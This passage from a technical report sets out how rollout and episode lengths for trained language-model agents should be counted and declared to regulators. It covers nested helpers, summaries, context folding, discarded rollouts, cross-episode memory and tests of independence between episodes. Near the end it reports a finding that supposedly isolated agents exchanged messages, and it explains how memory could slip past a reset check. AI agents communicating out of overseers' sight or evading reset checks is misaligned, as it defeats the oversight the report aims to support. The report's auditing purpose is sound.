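Some systems allow helpers to start helpers of their own. A cap on each agent's turns is then a poor guide to the size of the whole rollout. Suppose every agent may make 40 model calls and start five helpers, all in a single call. The table shows the totals if every agent makes all 40 calls and every agent above the lowest level starts five helpers.

| Levels of helpers below the lead | Agents | Critical steps | All model calls |
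|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| One | 6 | 80 | 240 |
| Two | 31 | 120 | 1,240 |
| Three | 156 | 160 | 6,240 |

A developer could truthfully declare "at most 40 turns per agent" for every row of the table. Each further level adds 40 critical steps but multiplies the total by about five. Moonshot's formula has no term for a helper's own helpers, so the table counts the time a helper spends waiting for them as part of that helper's steps. Without this adjustment, the last three rows would all show 80 critical steps.

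ArcticSwarm illustrates how hard it can be to interpret even a small set of caps. Yoon and colleagues allow the lead 1,200 turns and each sub-agent 200, with up to 16 sub-agents per question. If the cap of 200 covers everything a sub-agent does, the most turns that a question can take is

1,200 + 16 × 200 = 4,400.

But a sub-agent that finishes one task can take another. If its count restarted with each task, and each of the 16 sub-agents completed five tasks, the maximum would be

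1,200 + 16 × 5 × 200 = 17,200.

Yoon and colleagues write that "each subagent runs at most 200 turns", which supports the lower figure, although the phrase could also describe a count that restarts with each assignment. Reuse was rare for at least one type of work, since 98.3% of isolated browsing tasks began with a new sub-agent. A declaration should still specify whether a cap applies to an agent or to an assignment, because the difference could be large in a system that reuses sub-agents more often.

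Caps that apply to a whole question are easier to interpret. ArcticSwarm's limit of 16 covers every sub-agent created for a question, including those that only review other agents' findings. In a system with nested helpers, such a limit would stop the number of agents from multiplying with each level. One lead and at most 16 helpers, each limited to 40 calls, could make no more than 680 calls in total, however they were arranged. ArcticSwarm also has a time limit, 20,000 seconds per question in its main tests, which applies even if the turn count restarts.

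Actual use can differ greatly from what the caps allow. In one test, Yoon and colleagues varied the maximum number of sub-agents from 8 to 48. If the turn cap covers a sub-agent's whole lifetime, this raised the maximum number of turns from 2,800 to 10,800. Accuracy changed by at most 3.3 percentage points, which they explain by the fact that the lead determines how long the search lasts. The test used finished models, not training rollouts, but it is another reason for a declaration to give actual totals as well as caps.

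### Osogami's action graphs

Osogami recognises that a limit on the length of one agent's action sequence doesn't work when several agents cooperate. He argues that if one agent passes its results to another and both continue working, a regulator shouldn't assess their sequences separately. He proposes representing their joint behaviour as an action tree, which branches when an agent hands over work. In more complex cases, branches can also join, so the tree becomes a graph.

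The briefing needs a graph because its actions branch. The lead's actions form a single line until it starts the helpers, when the line splits into five branches. The branches rejoin when the lead reads the helpers' results. If each model call counts as one action, the graph gives both the total amount of work (140 actions) and the number of critical steps (the 60 actions on its longest path).

Osogami extends his rule for sequences to these graphs, so a graph of N actions is acceptable if all graphs of N − 1 actions carry very low risk. A sixth helper that made 20 calls would add 20 actions to the briefing's graph, so the developer couldn't hide the extra work by running it in parallel.

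The rule would require far more evidence than the version for sequences. Ten actions in a row have only one shape, but if each action can lead to several others, ten actions can form trees of 719 different shapes. Graphs in which branches rejoin add more possibilities. A developer couldn't realistically show that every arrangement is safe, so a workable rule would probably also limit the number of parallel branches and levels of nested sub-agents.

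If one agent coordinates the others, Osogami suggests that it monitor their actions and keep the graph within the limit. Without a coordinator, the agents would have to report their actions to one another.

He has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance, without any of them knowing it. For example, one company's agent might publish a list of medicines in short supply, which another company's agent uses to place orders. Each company would have a complete record of its own agent's actions, but neither record would show that those actions were part of a larger graph. This is less of a problem in training, where the developer can run each rollout in a separate environment. It is much harder to control when agents work on the open internet, whether in training or in use.

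### Orchestration traces as a record

Zhang's survey offers a possible format for recording this kind of graph, called an orchestration trace, which lists events and shows which ones depended on which others. The events include decisions by the lead, the creation of sub-agents, messages, tool calls, returned results and the point at which an agent combines several results. Each event is labelled with the agent, its role and the content.

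For the briefing, the trace would show five helpers starting from one decision by the lead and five results returning to the lead. It would also show that the lead's next decision depends on all five results, which a log that only nests each operation inside a larger one would not. A reader could follow the connections to find the longest chain, or count events across all the agents to find the total.

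Zhang has published a machine-readable version of the format, with an example trace and a program that checks whether a trace follows the rules. He intends the format for classifying and auditing research, and presents the underlying definition as a working abstraction, not a new theory. A regulator would need to adapt the format for declarations.

The main change would be to record every model call as an event. Zhang's definition includes tool calls and messages but has no separate event type for model calls, so a helper that reasoned over several calls without using a tool could appear less active than it was. Each model call would also need a label for the model that produced it and the rewards, if any, that weighted its update. With those additions, an outside body could calculate the lead's 40 turns, the 60 critical steps and the 140 calls from the same file, and tell whether the developer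 had trained the helpers or frozen them.

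## Truncated, summarised, resumed and discarded rollouts

An agent's context window fills up because the software usually adds everything to it, including the agent's reasoning, tool requests and results. *ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a search agent with a 32,000-token window on BrowseComp, the set of difficult research questions that Moonshot also used. The agent's successful attempts mostly fitted in the window, but its failed ones often exceeded it and the software had to cut them off.

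Developers have three main ways to let an agent continue. The software can drop the oldest text. It can clear the window and restart the agent from a summary, as it does for the lead agent in the medicines briefing. Or the agent can open a separate branch for part of the task and "fold" it when finished, which replaces the branch's text with a short result.

Dropping text is the crudest method. On GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants, the largest agent that Wu and colleagues tested scored 45.0% without truncation or summaries, 40.1% when the software kept only the latest 22,000 tokens, and 47.3% with summaries.

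An output stays in the credit span even after it is removed from the window. Suppose the software showed the lead only its last ten model calls. By the fifteenth call, the first search would be out of view, but it would already have shaped the second call, which shaped the third. A better first search could still have led to a better briefing. The earlier work stops mattering only if nothing carries over from it, as text, files or anything else.

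### Training across summaries

ReSum-GRPO is the training method that Wu and colleagues built for agents that restart from summaries. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is the common name for the group comparison that produces the advantage. The method works as follows:

1. The agent reasons, requests a search or a web page, and reads the result. It repeats this cycle until its window is nearly full.
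2. The software sends the accumulated text to a separate model, which summarises the evidence.
3. The software clears the window, and the agent restarts with the original question and the summary.
4. This continues until the agent answers or exhausts its budget, which counts as a failure.
5. The software cuts the rollout at each summary, so K summaries produce K + 1 segments. Each segment's input is the question plus the latest summary, if there is one. Its output is everything the agent wrote before the next cut, and the loss mask excludes the tool results.
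6. Another model compares the final answer with the correct one and returns a reward of 1 or 0.
7. The software calculates one advantage for the whole rollout and applies it to every segment.

Wu and colleagues write that each segment "forms an individual training episode". A developer could cite that sentence to declare the lead's work as four episodes of ten model calls. But if this rollout is one of two successes in eight attempts, all four segments receive the same advantage of about +1.73, based on an answer that appears only in the last segment.

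Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, show why the cuts don't matter to the update. Written segment by segment, the basic update for one rollout is

Σ over segments j ( Σ over outputs t in segment j ( A × ∇ log π(o_t | c_t) ) )

where A is the rollout's single advantage. Every output belongs to exactly one segment, so this double sum is the same as a single sum over all the outputs. A reset changes c_t, the text the policy had read, but it doesn't change A. In their words, the segment index "is only bookkeeping".

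Wu and colleagues trained search agents of three sizes on 1,000 questions, in four passes through the set. Training took roughly 1.5 times as long as ordinary GRPO because rollouts could continue past the first full window. The table gives the results for the largest agent, which has 30 billion parameters.

| Training | Summaries during the test | GAIA | BrowseComp | BrowseComp in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
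| None | No | 45.0% | 12.8% | 23.9% |
| None | Yes | 47.3% | 16.0% | 24.1% |
| Ordinary GRPO | No | 48.2% | 14.3% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary GRPO | Yes | 48.5% | 15.0% | 29.3% |
| ReSum-GRPO | Yes | 48.5% | 18.3% | 33.3% |

Training across summaries added three or four percentage points on the two BrowseComp tests and nothing on GAIA. The agent in the fourth row never trained past one full window, yet it gained six points on the Chinese questions when summaries let it keep going. An accurate declaration that its training rollouts were short would therefore not have ruled out longer work in use.

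### Who writes the summary

ReSum gets its summaries from a model that Wu and colleagues had prepared with more than 9,000 examples. Reinforcement learning updates the agent but not this model, so the summaries, like a frozen helper's outputs, belong to the causal span but not the credit span. If the lead in the briefing wrote its three summaries in separate calls, a developer could use a fixed model for those calls and reduce the credit span from 40 outputs to 37.

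In SUPO, the policy writes its own summaries. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes the method as a free-form rolling summary with uniform credit for the whole rollout. The reward therefore trains the policy to summarise as well as to search.

Xie and colleagues trained an agent with SUPO-style summaries for comparison with their own method. By the end of training, its rollouts averaged 62.5 turns, and the software stored each one as an average of 4.18 records, or about 15 turns per record. A developer who counted each record as an episode could report about a quarter of the true length.

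*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter form of summary to train a model to answer questions about long documents. The model reads about 5,000 tokens at a time and keeps a memory of at most 1,024 tokens, which it rewrites after each passage. It then answers from the question and the memory alone. Each of these steps is a separate conversation with its own context. The reward depends on the answer in the last conversation, but the resulting advantage applies to all of them, so the model learns to save facts that will be useful many steps later.

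Training used documents of about 60,000 tokens, each requiring about 12 memory updates and a final answer. The larger of the two models scored 83.6% on documents of 56,000 tokens and 71.1% on documents of 3.5 million tokens, which take about 700 updates. The window never exceeded roughly 8,000 tokens. A declaration that gave the window size as the episode length would omit both the roughly 13 calls in a training rollout and the much longer sequences the model could handle after training.

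FoldGRPO trains an agent to decide for itself when to fold. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, gave the agent one tool that opens a branch and another that closes it with a message to the main thread. The policy writes that message, so the reward trains it too. The final reward R is 1 or 0, and the software can add a penalty Q to particular tokens before it calculates their advantage:

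advantage = (clip(R + Q, 0, 1) − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ come from the group's final rewards, as in the basic formula, and "clip" keeps the sum between 0 and 1. There are three penalties:

- −1 for tokens in the main thread once it fills more than half the window, except in turns that open a branch
- −0.2 for every token in a branch that strayed from its subtask, as judged by another model
- −1 for every token in a turn with a failed tool call

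If two of eight attempts succeed, as before, most outputs in a successful attempt get an advantage of +1.73, but those in a branch that strayed get about +1.27 and those in a failed tool call get −0.58. In an unsuccessful attempt the penalties have no effect, because the sum can't go below 0. The penalty for a failed call applies to only one turn, but the final reward applies to the whole rollout. A declaration should therefore give the span of each reward separately, starting with the longest.

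| Method | What carries over | Who writes it | Credit for earlier outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReSum-GRPO | Summary | A separate, fixed model | The rollout's advantage |
| SUPO | Summary | The policy | The rollout's advantage |
| MemAgent | Memory of limited length | The policy | The rollout's advantage |
| FoldGRPO | Result of each branch | The policy | The final reward, less any penalties |

After FoldGRPO training, the agent averaged 96.5 tool calls on a set of software repairs, up from 72.8, while its context window stayed at 32,768 tokens. Sun and colleagues point out that a branch is much like a sub-agent, except that the main thread waits for it. A declaration could describe the same system as one agent that folds its context or as a team of up to 11 agents. The total number of model calls is the same under both descriptions.

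### Credit that skips or branches

Some methods shorten the credit span when they manage the context. Xie and colleagues designed ECHO because they thought uniform credit also rewarded useless searches. After each turn, the policy writes a short note labelled with the turn's number. When the window fills, the policy selects up to eight notes to keep, and the software adds the three most recent ones. If the rollout scores above its group's average, the advantage applies to the final segment, the notes in the last selection, the turns those notes came from, and the act of selecting. Everything else gets no credit, and a rollout that scores below average produces no update.

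On a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, ECHO answered 43.4% of questions correctly, compared with 36.1% for SUPO-style summaries. Its rollouts were also shorter, at 45.3 turns.

In the briefing, the lead's last segment has ten calls, and at most 11 earlier turns could receive credit. Excluding the notes and selections, the span is therefore 21 outputs instead of 40. The lower figure is accurate, but the 21 outputs may not be consecutive. If they include the first search, the reward at the end still reinforces a decision made 39 calls earlier. A declaration should therefore also give the number of model calls between the earliest credited output and the reward.

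*ContextPilot* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) splits rollouts in a way that makes both their length and their number hard to interpret. The agent edits its own context, and each edit ends a "snapshot", which the software treats as an independent training sample. For each question, the agent makes eight full attempts with at most eight snapshots each. The software then returns to important edits and samples new continuations from them until it has 128 snapshots. An intermediate snapshot's reward is the average reward of all the finished attempts that pass through it. For example, if only correctness counts and three of four attempts succeed, the snapshot's reward is 0.75.

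Suppose the software returned to the lead's twentieth call and sampled three more continuations of 20 calls each. There would then be four paths from the request to a finished briefing, each 40 calls long, but only 100 calls in total because the paths share the first 20. A counting rule should measure length along each path and count shared calls once in the total. Each final reward has a credit span of 40 because it affects the shared outputs through the average.

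### One training sample per model call

Records are shortest when a developer stores each model call separately. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. The software splits each attempt into pairs of what the model saw and how it responded, then gives every response the final reward for the whole attempt. Fu and colleagues say that Agent Lightning, one of the open-source frameworks Cheng and colleagues compared, also converts an agent's experience into single steps, each with a state, an action and a reward.

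In an earlier stage of reinforcement learning, the Minecraft agent received a reward of 1 if a single response matched the correct action, so the credit span was one output. In the later stage, the reward depended on whether the agent completed the task, so the span covered the whole attempt. The later stage used about 1.3 million samples, which look much like those from the earlier stage. A developer could therefore describe the later samples as 1.3 million one-step episodes, and the error would not be visible from their shape.

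The table shows what happens to the briefing when the final reward trains both the lead and its helpers.

| How the software stores the rollout | Records | Longest record | Credit span |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a whole | 1 | 140 calls | 140 calls |
| One record per context window | 9 | 20 calls | 140 calls |
| One record per model call | 140 | 1 call | 140 calls |

The longest record falls from 140 calls to 20 because each helper makes 20 calls in one window, while the lead makes ten calls in each of its four windows. The reward and the outputs it reinforces are the same in every row.

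How a rollout is stored can still affect how strongly the reward acts on each output. ReSum-GRPO averages over segments, so a rollout with four segments has four times the weight of a rollout with one. He and colleagues give each attempt equal weight and divide that weight among its turns. MemAgent and FoldGRPO average over tokens, so the number of cuts does not affect the weighting. A developer could fairly say that splitting its records changed the training, but not that it shortened the span.

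The counting rule should therefore join all records from the same rollout and use that rollout's final reward. This requires each record to include a rollout identifier. Matching records by advantage isn't enough, because every failed rollout in a group can have the same advantage.

### Rollouts that outlast an update

Long rollouts also cause a scheduling problem. If most rollouts finish in minutes but a few take hours, expensive hardware sits idle until the last one ends. AgentJet allows this delay. Once it has enough finished episodes, its server rejects new ones and waits for those already running to finish before updating the model.

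Asynchronous systems generate rollouts and update the policy at the same time. Fu and colleagues credit AReaL with pioneering a fully asynchronous design, which made training search agents three to five times faster. Sun and colleagues also trained asynchronously and allowed the policy that produced a rollout to be up to five steps older than the policy being updated.

A developer can also pause an unfinished rollout, update the policy and let the new version continue from the same point. Moonshot used such partial rollouts for Kimi k1.5, a predecessor of Kimi K2.5. (Pan and colleagues use "partial rollout" for something else, the extra continuations that they sample from the middle of an attempt.)

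Suppose the lead pauses after 20 calls and a newer version of the policy makes the remaining 20. The software may store two records under two version numbers, but there is still one briefing and one grade. If the grade weights both halves, the credit span is 40 outputs. If the developer trains only on the newer version's half, the credit span is 20, but the causal span still includes everything. Either way, the lead's rollout is 40 calls long. The case is different if the developer ends the attempt at the pause and replaces the grade with a value estimate, as described earlier for time limits.

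Training on older outputs requires a correction, because the current policy might no longer write them. The software divides the probability that the current policy gives a token by the probability it had when the token was written. It then limits how much this ratio can affect the update. In FoldGRPO, the limits are 0.8 and 1.28. If a token's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.30, the ratio is 1.5, which exceeds the upper limit, so a positive advantage no longer makes the token more likely.

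The counting rule should include such a token in the credit span even though its update is zero, because the reward still enters the token's advantage. The ratio can also cross the limit partway through training on a single batch, so if the count depended on whether it had, an outside body would have to repeat the training to check the number.

For rollouts that span updates, a declaration should state the total number of model calls across all versions, the largest number of versions in one rollout, and whether the reward weighted the earlier parts.

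### Rollouts that training discards

Developers also sample many rollouts that they never use in an update, such as those in groups where every attempt earns the same reward, which leaves the policy nothing to learn. DAPO, a training method related to GRPO, filters out such groups with a technique called dynamic sampling. AgentJet has a similar setting that waits until enough tasks have produced mixed results. Fu and colleagues note that this takes more sampling.

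The filter can change the declared length considerably. Suppose a developer samples eight attempts at each of 100 tasks:

| Result | Tasks | Average model calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts fail | 30 | 60 |
| Some succeed | 50 | 30 |
| All attempts succeed | 20 | 10 |

All 800 attempts average 35 calls, but the 400 that remain after filtering average 30, because the discarded attempts were longer on average. These figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible, since Wu and colleagues found that failed searches used far more tokens than successful ones.

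AgentJet can also discard single episodes. When an episode ends, the software that ran the agent sends the server either a reward or an abort signal. An abort signal keeps the episode out of training. Developers need it for rollouts that fail because a website was down. Fu and colleagues also require it for test runs, which use the same server and must not become training data.

The signal itself doesn't prevent a developer from using it after seeing the result. If the developer aborts four of the six failures in the earlier group of eight and the software compares only the remaining attempts, the advantage of each success falls from +1.73 to +1, and that of each remaining failure falls from −0.58 to −1. The four aborted attempts produce no update themselves, but removing them changes the update from the other four.

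Discarded rollouts have no credit span, so a rule should count only the rollouts that entered an update towards the total credit span. Including calls from discarded rollouts would overstate what the reward reinforced. The rule should count every sampled rollout towards the amount of autonomous action, because an agent that emailed a supplier during a discarded attempt still sent the email.

The declaration should give the number and lengths of rollouts in each of these two sets, and the reasons for discarding the others. It should list technical failures, test runs, groups with identical rewards and rollouts over the length limit as separate categories. Wu and colleagues avoid the last category by keeping attempts that exceed their budget and marking them as failures. Those attempts can enter an update with a reward of 0, so the declaration should count them in both sets, using their length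 when the software stopped them.

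## Memory carried from one episode to the next

Work from one attempt often survives into the next, so a declared episode may begin in a state that earlier episodes prepared. One episode can affect another through four channels:

| Channel | What carries over | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| The network's internal state | Numbers that the network computed from earlier inputs | Returning those numbers to their starting values |
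| Text memory | Notes, reflections or a library of past cases that the software adds to later inputs | Starting from a fixed prompt and an empty library |
| The environment | Files, database entries, running programs | Rebuilding the environment from a fixed copy |
| Messages | Text that passes between attempts running at the same time | Keeping the attempts apart for as long as they run |

A developer who declares that "the environment resets after every episode" may have closed only the third channel.

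### Episodes and trials in RL²

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) predates language-model agents but provides the clearest terms for this. It describes training a recurrent neural network, which updates a hidden state at every step and uses it as memory. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and a trial is a series of episodes on the same task, such as several attempts at one maze. The software keeps the hidden state from one episode to the next within a trial and clears it between trials. Training maximises the total discounted reward of the trial rather than of each episode.

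In the maze experiment, each trial had two episodes of up to 250 steps, and the walls and the target stayed in place for both. After training, the agent's successful routes through small mazes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. The network's weights don't change within a trial, so the improvement had to come from the hidden state. The agent had learned to explore first and then use what it had found, although it sometimes failed to retain the target's location. When Duan and colleagues ran it for five episodes, the later routes averaged between 42 and 44 steps, so most of the benefit lasted beyond the trial length used in training.

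In their experiment with simulated slot machines, each episode was a single pull of one machine, and a trial could contain 500 pulls. With five machines and 100 pulls, the trained network collected an average reward of 78.7, compared with 49.9 for choosing at random and 78.3 for the Gittins index, a strategy mathematicians developed for such problems. A developer could therefore correctly declare an episode length of one step for an agent that had learned to gather information across 100 steps.

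In RL², memory lasts throughout a trial, and later rewards in the trial count towards earlier actions. A developer can implement the first without the second, so a declaration needs to report them separately.

### Language models trained across attempts

For a language model, text in the context window can do the work of the hidden state. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the idea in a method called LaMer:

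1. The policy attempts a task, such as a Minesweeper board.
2. If it fails, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt.
3. The environment returns to the same initial state, and the policy tries again with its earlier attempts and reflections in the context window.
4. The trial ends when the policy succeeds or has used three episodes.

The return that trains an action in episode n is

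G = g_n + Σ γ^(m − n) × g_m

where g_n is the reward still to come in that episode, the sum runs over the later episodes m, and g_m is the return of each. The discount between episodes, γ, was 0.6 by default. Suppose that only the third attempt succeeds, with a reward of 1 and no discount within episodes. Actions in the third episode then have a return of 1, those in the second 0.6 and those in the first 0.36. The reward from the next episode also trains the reflection itself.

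The table compares LaMer with the best conventional method that Jiang and colleagues tested with the same small model. It gives the percentage of tasks each solved within one, two and three attempts.

| Task | Training | One attempt | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Separate episodes | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | Separate episodes | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
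| | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop, a simulated shopping site | Separate episodes | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

On Minesweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third. This is consistent with training having taught the policy to give up some early success for information it could use later. LaMer made no such trade on Sokoban, perhaps because the whole board is visible from the start, which leaves less to discover. In Carlsmith's terms, a single attempt in LaMer is an intuitive episode but not the incentivized one.

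A declaration that gave only the number of episodes and their maximum length would describe the conventional training run and the LaMer run identically. For each task, the conventional method sampled 24 independent attempts, and LaMer sampled eight trials of three attempts each. Jiang and colleagues chose these numbers so that both methods used the same number of attempts for each update.

Memory and credit change together in that comparison. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, separated them. Their search agent answers a question, reflects on the attempt and answers again, and they call the whole series a "meta-episode". Each attempt has its own reward, and the advantage for attempt n is

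A_n = r_n + γ × r_(n+1) + γ² × r_(n+2) + …

where each r is the attempt's reward minus the average reward for the same position in the other meta-episodes. They normally set γ to 1. When they set it to 0, the agent could still read its earlier attempts, but later rewards no longer trained the outputs in those attempts. Average accuracy on seven sets of questions fell from 46.0% to 43.8%. An agent trained on separate episodes scored 42.1% in their main results and 43.5% in the table for this comparison, so memory without later credit added little. The differences are small, but they suggest that credit across episodes has an effect of its own.

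In another variant, Xiao and colleagues ignored the opening attempts' own rewards and used only the rewards from later attempts to update the model on them. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 43.2% on a harder set of questions that needed longer searches, but fell on the seven other sets. A list of rewards by episode would show the opening attempts as unrewarded, even though later rewards fully determined their updates.

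Using the paper's terms, a developer could also count one record as a single meta-episode, three episodes, three turns or a dozen micro-episodes. The paper uses "turn" for a whole attempt that ends in an answer, and suggests treating each interaction with a tool as a "micro-episode".

An agent can also keep improving beyond the trial length used in training. The agent that Xiao and colleagues trained did so when they allowed it more attempts. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) reports a similar result for a model trained to write reflections, with gains continuing past the four rounds in its training data.

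### Memory that grows while the weights stay fixed

An agent can also improve between episodes without any update to the language model. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, built a research agent from OpenAI models whose weights they left unchanged. After each task, the software stores the task, the agent's plan and whether it succeeded in a "case bank". When a new task arrives, the software retrieves a few past cases and adds them to the input of the model that writes the plan. The agent's behaviour follows

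π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

where the sum runs over the cases c in the case bank M. Here s is the current situation, μ is the probability of retrieving a case, and p is the probability that the language model produces output a after reading it. The language model's p never changes, but the agent's behaviour does, because M grows.

The language model has no credit span here because no reward updates it. The causal span can reach back to the earliest task in the case bank. As with frozen helpers, a regulator who wants to limit unsupervised work would need to use the causal span.

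The evidence that the case bank helps is mixed. In the more convincing test, Zhou and colleagues filled it with cases from four sets of questions and tested the agent on three others, where the cases improved accuracy by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points. They also ran five passes over a larger collection, and accuracy with the simpler retrieval method rose from 79.8% to 84.9%. But it also rose without the case bank, from 78.7% to 84.5%, so the memory can't explain most of that improvement.

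In a second version, a small network learns which stored cases are likely to help. Zhou and colleagues describe their approach as "memory-based online reinforcement learning". *ENGRAM* (2026) sorts such systems by whether they update the acting language model, and it doesn't count training a memory controller as such an update. A developer could therefore truthfully describe this version either as using reinforcement learning or as leaving the language model untrained. To prevent confusion, a declaration should list every component that training updates, including those outside the language model, and give the start date of any memory that episodes share.

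### Ten briefings and one notes file

Suppose the lead agent from the running example works without helpers and writes ten briefings in a row, each on a different group of medicines and each taking 40 model calls. The software clears the agent's context window before each briefing but leaves one notes file in its workspace. A grader scores every briefing.

Researchers already train agents to use files this way within a task. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026), the workspace lasts for a whole episode while the software repeatedly clears the context window. An earlier paper, *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), shows how a later result can train the model call that wrote a file. It calculates advantages backwards from the end of the record:

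δ_t = r_t + γ × (1 − e_t) × V_(t+1) − V_t

A_t = δ_t + γ × λ × (1 − e_t) × A_(t+1)

V is the value estimate, δ_t measures how much better a response did than that estimate predicted, and λ helps set how quickly credit fades. The marker e_t is 1 where an episode ends, and the calculation then leaves out the later advantage and the value estimate for what follows. Elsewhere e_t is 0, so later results contribute to the advantages of earlier responses.

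In the ten-briefing example, this marker determines how many briefings are credited together. With γ and λ at 1, leaving the marker at 0 until the tenth briefing sums the returns over all ten, while setting it to 1 after every briefing rewards each one separately. The notes file carries over from one briefing to the next in both cases.

| | Returns summed over ten briefings | Each briefing rewarded alone |
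|---|---|---|
| Credit span of the first grade | 40 calls | 40 calls |
| Credit span of the tenth grade | 400 calls | 40 calls |
| Causal span of the tenth grade | 400 calls | 400 calls |

Suppose writing careful notes lowers the current briefing's score by 0.02, because it uses up calls, and raises each of the nine later scores by 0.03. If returns are summed across briefings, careful notes in the first briefing are worth −0.02 + 9 × 0.03 = +0.25, so training encourages them. If each briefing is rewarded only for its own score, they are worth −0.02 and training discourages them. With LaMer's discount of 0.6 between episodes, they would be worth about +0.02, so training would still encourage them.

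An agent can still learn a good deal about using memory when each episode is rewarded separately. If the file contains the address of a useful database, an agent that reads the file will write a better briefing and earn more reward immediately. The agent can also learn to write notes that help it after a context reset within the same briefing, and those notes remain available for the next one. But separate rewards don't directly train the agent to accept a lower score on one briefing for a better start on the next.

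Carlsmith explains this by saying that updates favour actions that did well within an episode, not whatever gave the agent a good start. He is not certain, because if the agent doesn't know whether its start is good or bad, a good start brings more reward than expected, and the update then reinforces whatever the agent did there, which might include the habit that produced the good start.

The policy-gradient formula largely answers this doubt. For any text c that the policy has read, the probabilities of all its possible outputs add up to 1, so

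Σ π(o | c) × ∇ log π(o | c) = ∇ Σ π(o | c) = 0

A bonus that depends only on the starting state multiplies every term by the same amount, so the sum remains zero. If the policy chooses between two outputs with equal probability, a good start will sometimes reinforce one and sometimes the other. These effects cancel over many samples but may not in a small batch. The argument also doesn't cover other algorithms, such as the Q-learning that produced cooperation between episodes in Krueger's experiments.

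Group sampling raises a related problem. If eight attempts at the fifth briefing start with eight different notes files, one may score above average only because it inherited a better file. *Memory-R2* (2026) argues that earlier methods for training memory agents don't address how to assign credit across sessions when memories have diverged, and proposes a fairer comparison. Starting all eight attempts from the same copy of the file would also remove that difference.

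A developer can keep the long returns but exclude the calls that handle memory. In a control experiment, *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* leaves the rewards unchanged but updates the policy only on responses that don't access the memory folder. If each briefing had three such memory calls, the credit span of the tenth grade would fall from 400 calls to 370, while the causal span would stay at 400. According to the paper, training on the remaining responses can still change how the agent uses its memory.

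Developers have a reason to lengthen these spans. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how training assigns credit, finds that the delay between a memory action and its effects is far longer than current methods usually look ahead. To train an agent to keep notes for next month's work, developers need some signal from next month's results, or from someone's prediction of them.

### A test for independence between episodes

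To decide whether the ten briefings are separate episodes, an outside body can apply an independence test: after a declared reset, does the distribution of starting states depend on what the policy wrote earlier? If S is the starting state and H is the policy's earlier outputs, the episodes are independent when

P(S | H) = P(S)

for every possible H. The starting state has to include everything the next attempt can read or act on, including any hidden state, the prompt, stored memories, files, running programs and outside services. It has to exclude the model's weights, because training changes them in response to earlier outputs and no training run could otherwise pass.

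A narrower definition would miss obvious cases. In *Meta-TTL* (2026), the software resets the environment before each episode, but a second model reads the history of earlier episodes and writes new guidance for the agent. That guidance becomes the agent's entire system prompt, the standing instructions it reads first. An inspector who checked only the environment would find a perfect reset, as they would for LaMer.

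An outside body could check independence by comparing digital fingerprints of the prompt and files at the start of different attempts at the same task. It could also have a test agent write a unique string everywhere it can, trigger the declared reset and then search for the string. A third check is to freeze the weights, present tasks in random order and see whether performance depends on a task's position. This would have exposed the memory in RL² if applied to repeated attempts at the same maze, because the routes became shorter between the first and second episodes. It would miss memory that changed the agent's behaviour without changing its score.

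Fingerprints cover only what the inspector can copy. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering training rollouts after a failure, saves the state of each sandbox, which it defines as the sandbox's files and running programs. Its guarantee doesn't cover remote services the agent can write to, or storage shared with the host machine. A reset check that examined only files and running programs would miss the same things. If the lead agent saved its notes in an online document, the tenth briefing could depend on the first even if every sandbox started out identical.

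Rare failures are hard to catch by sampling. If one reset in 1,000 leaves a file behind, an inspector who examines 300 resets has about a 74% chance of finding nothing wrong. Tracing where the agent can write is therefore more reliable than sampling alone.

The test can also fail for reasons unrelated to memory. Many developers choose the next task based on how the policy did on earlier ones, which makes the starting state depend on the policy's outputs even if every sandbox is clean. For example, a policy that fails may receive easier tasks, which is different from inheriting a notes file. The developer should declare the selection rule so that the inspector can run the test separately for each task.

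The inspector also has to decide how far back to look for earlier outputs. When Zhou and colleagues ran the final test of Memento on GAIA, the agent used only cases stored during validation, a preliminary round on other questions. Attempts in the final test could be independent of one another and still all depend on the validation round. The inspector's test should therefore include outputs from before the declared run.

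A clean start also doesn't guarantee that attempts stay separate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages. An inspector has to examine what enters each attempt while it runs to detect such exchanges, because the starting states could all pass inspection.

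If a series of episodes fails the test because they share memory, a counting rule should treat the series as one trial. The causal span then runs across the trial, and the update formula shows how much of it belongs to the credit span. Some agents are meant never to start afresh. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, describes systems that carry information across the resets in standard tests. For an agent trained this way, the declaration could give the date its memory began and the number of model calls it has made since.

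## Self-play and environments with several agents

Suppose a language model plays chess against itself, an arrangement called self-play, and each side makes 30 moves. The developer could report one episode of 60 turns, because a single policy produced every move from the starting position to the result. It could also report two episodes of 30 turns each, because each side has its own instructions and its own reward.

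The right number depends on what a regulator wants to know. A limit on how long a model acts without a person should use 60, since nobody intervenes during the game and each move responds to the one before. A count of the decisions that training directs towards a single goal should use 30, because a reward for White's win reinforces only White's moves. Those 30 moves still span the whole game, with the first coming 59 moves before the end, so "30 turns" is misleading unless the declaration also gives the length of the game.

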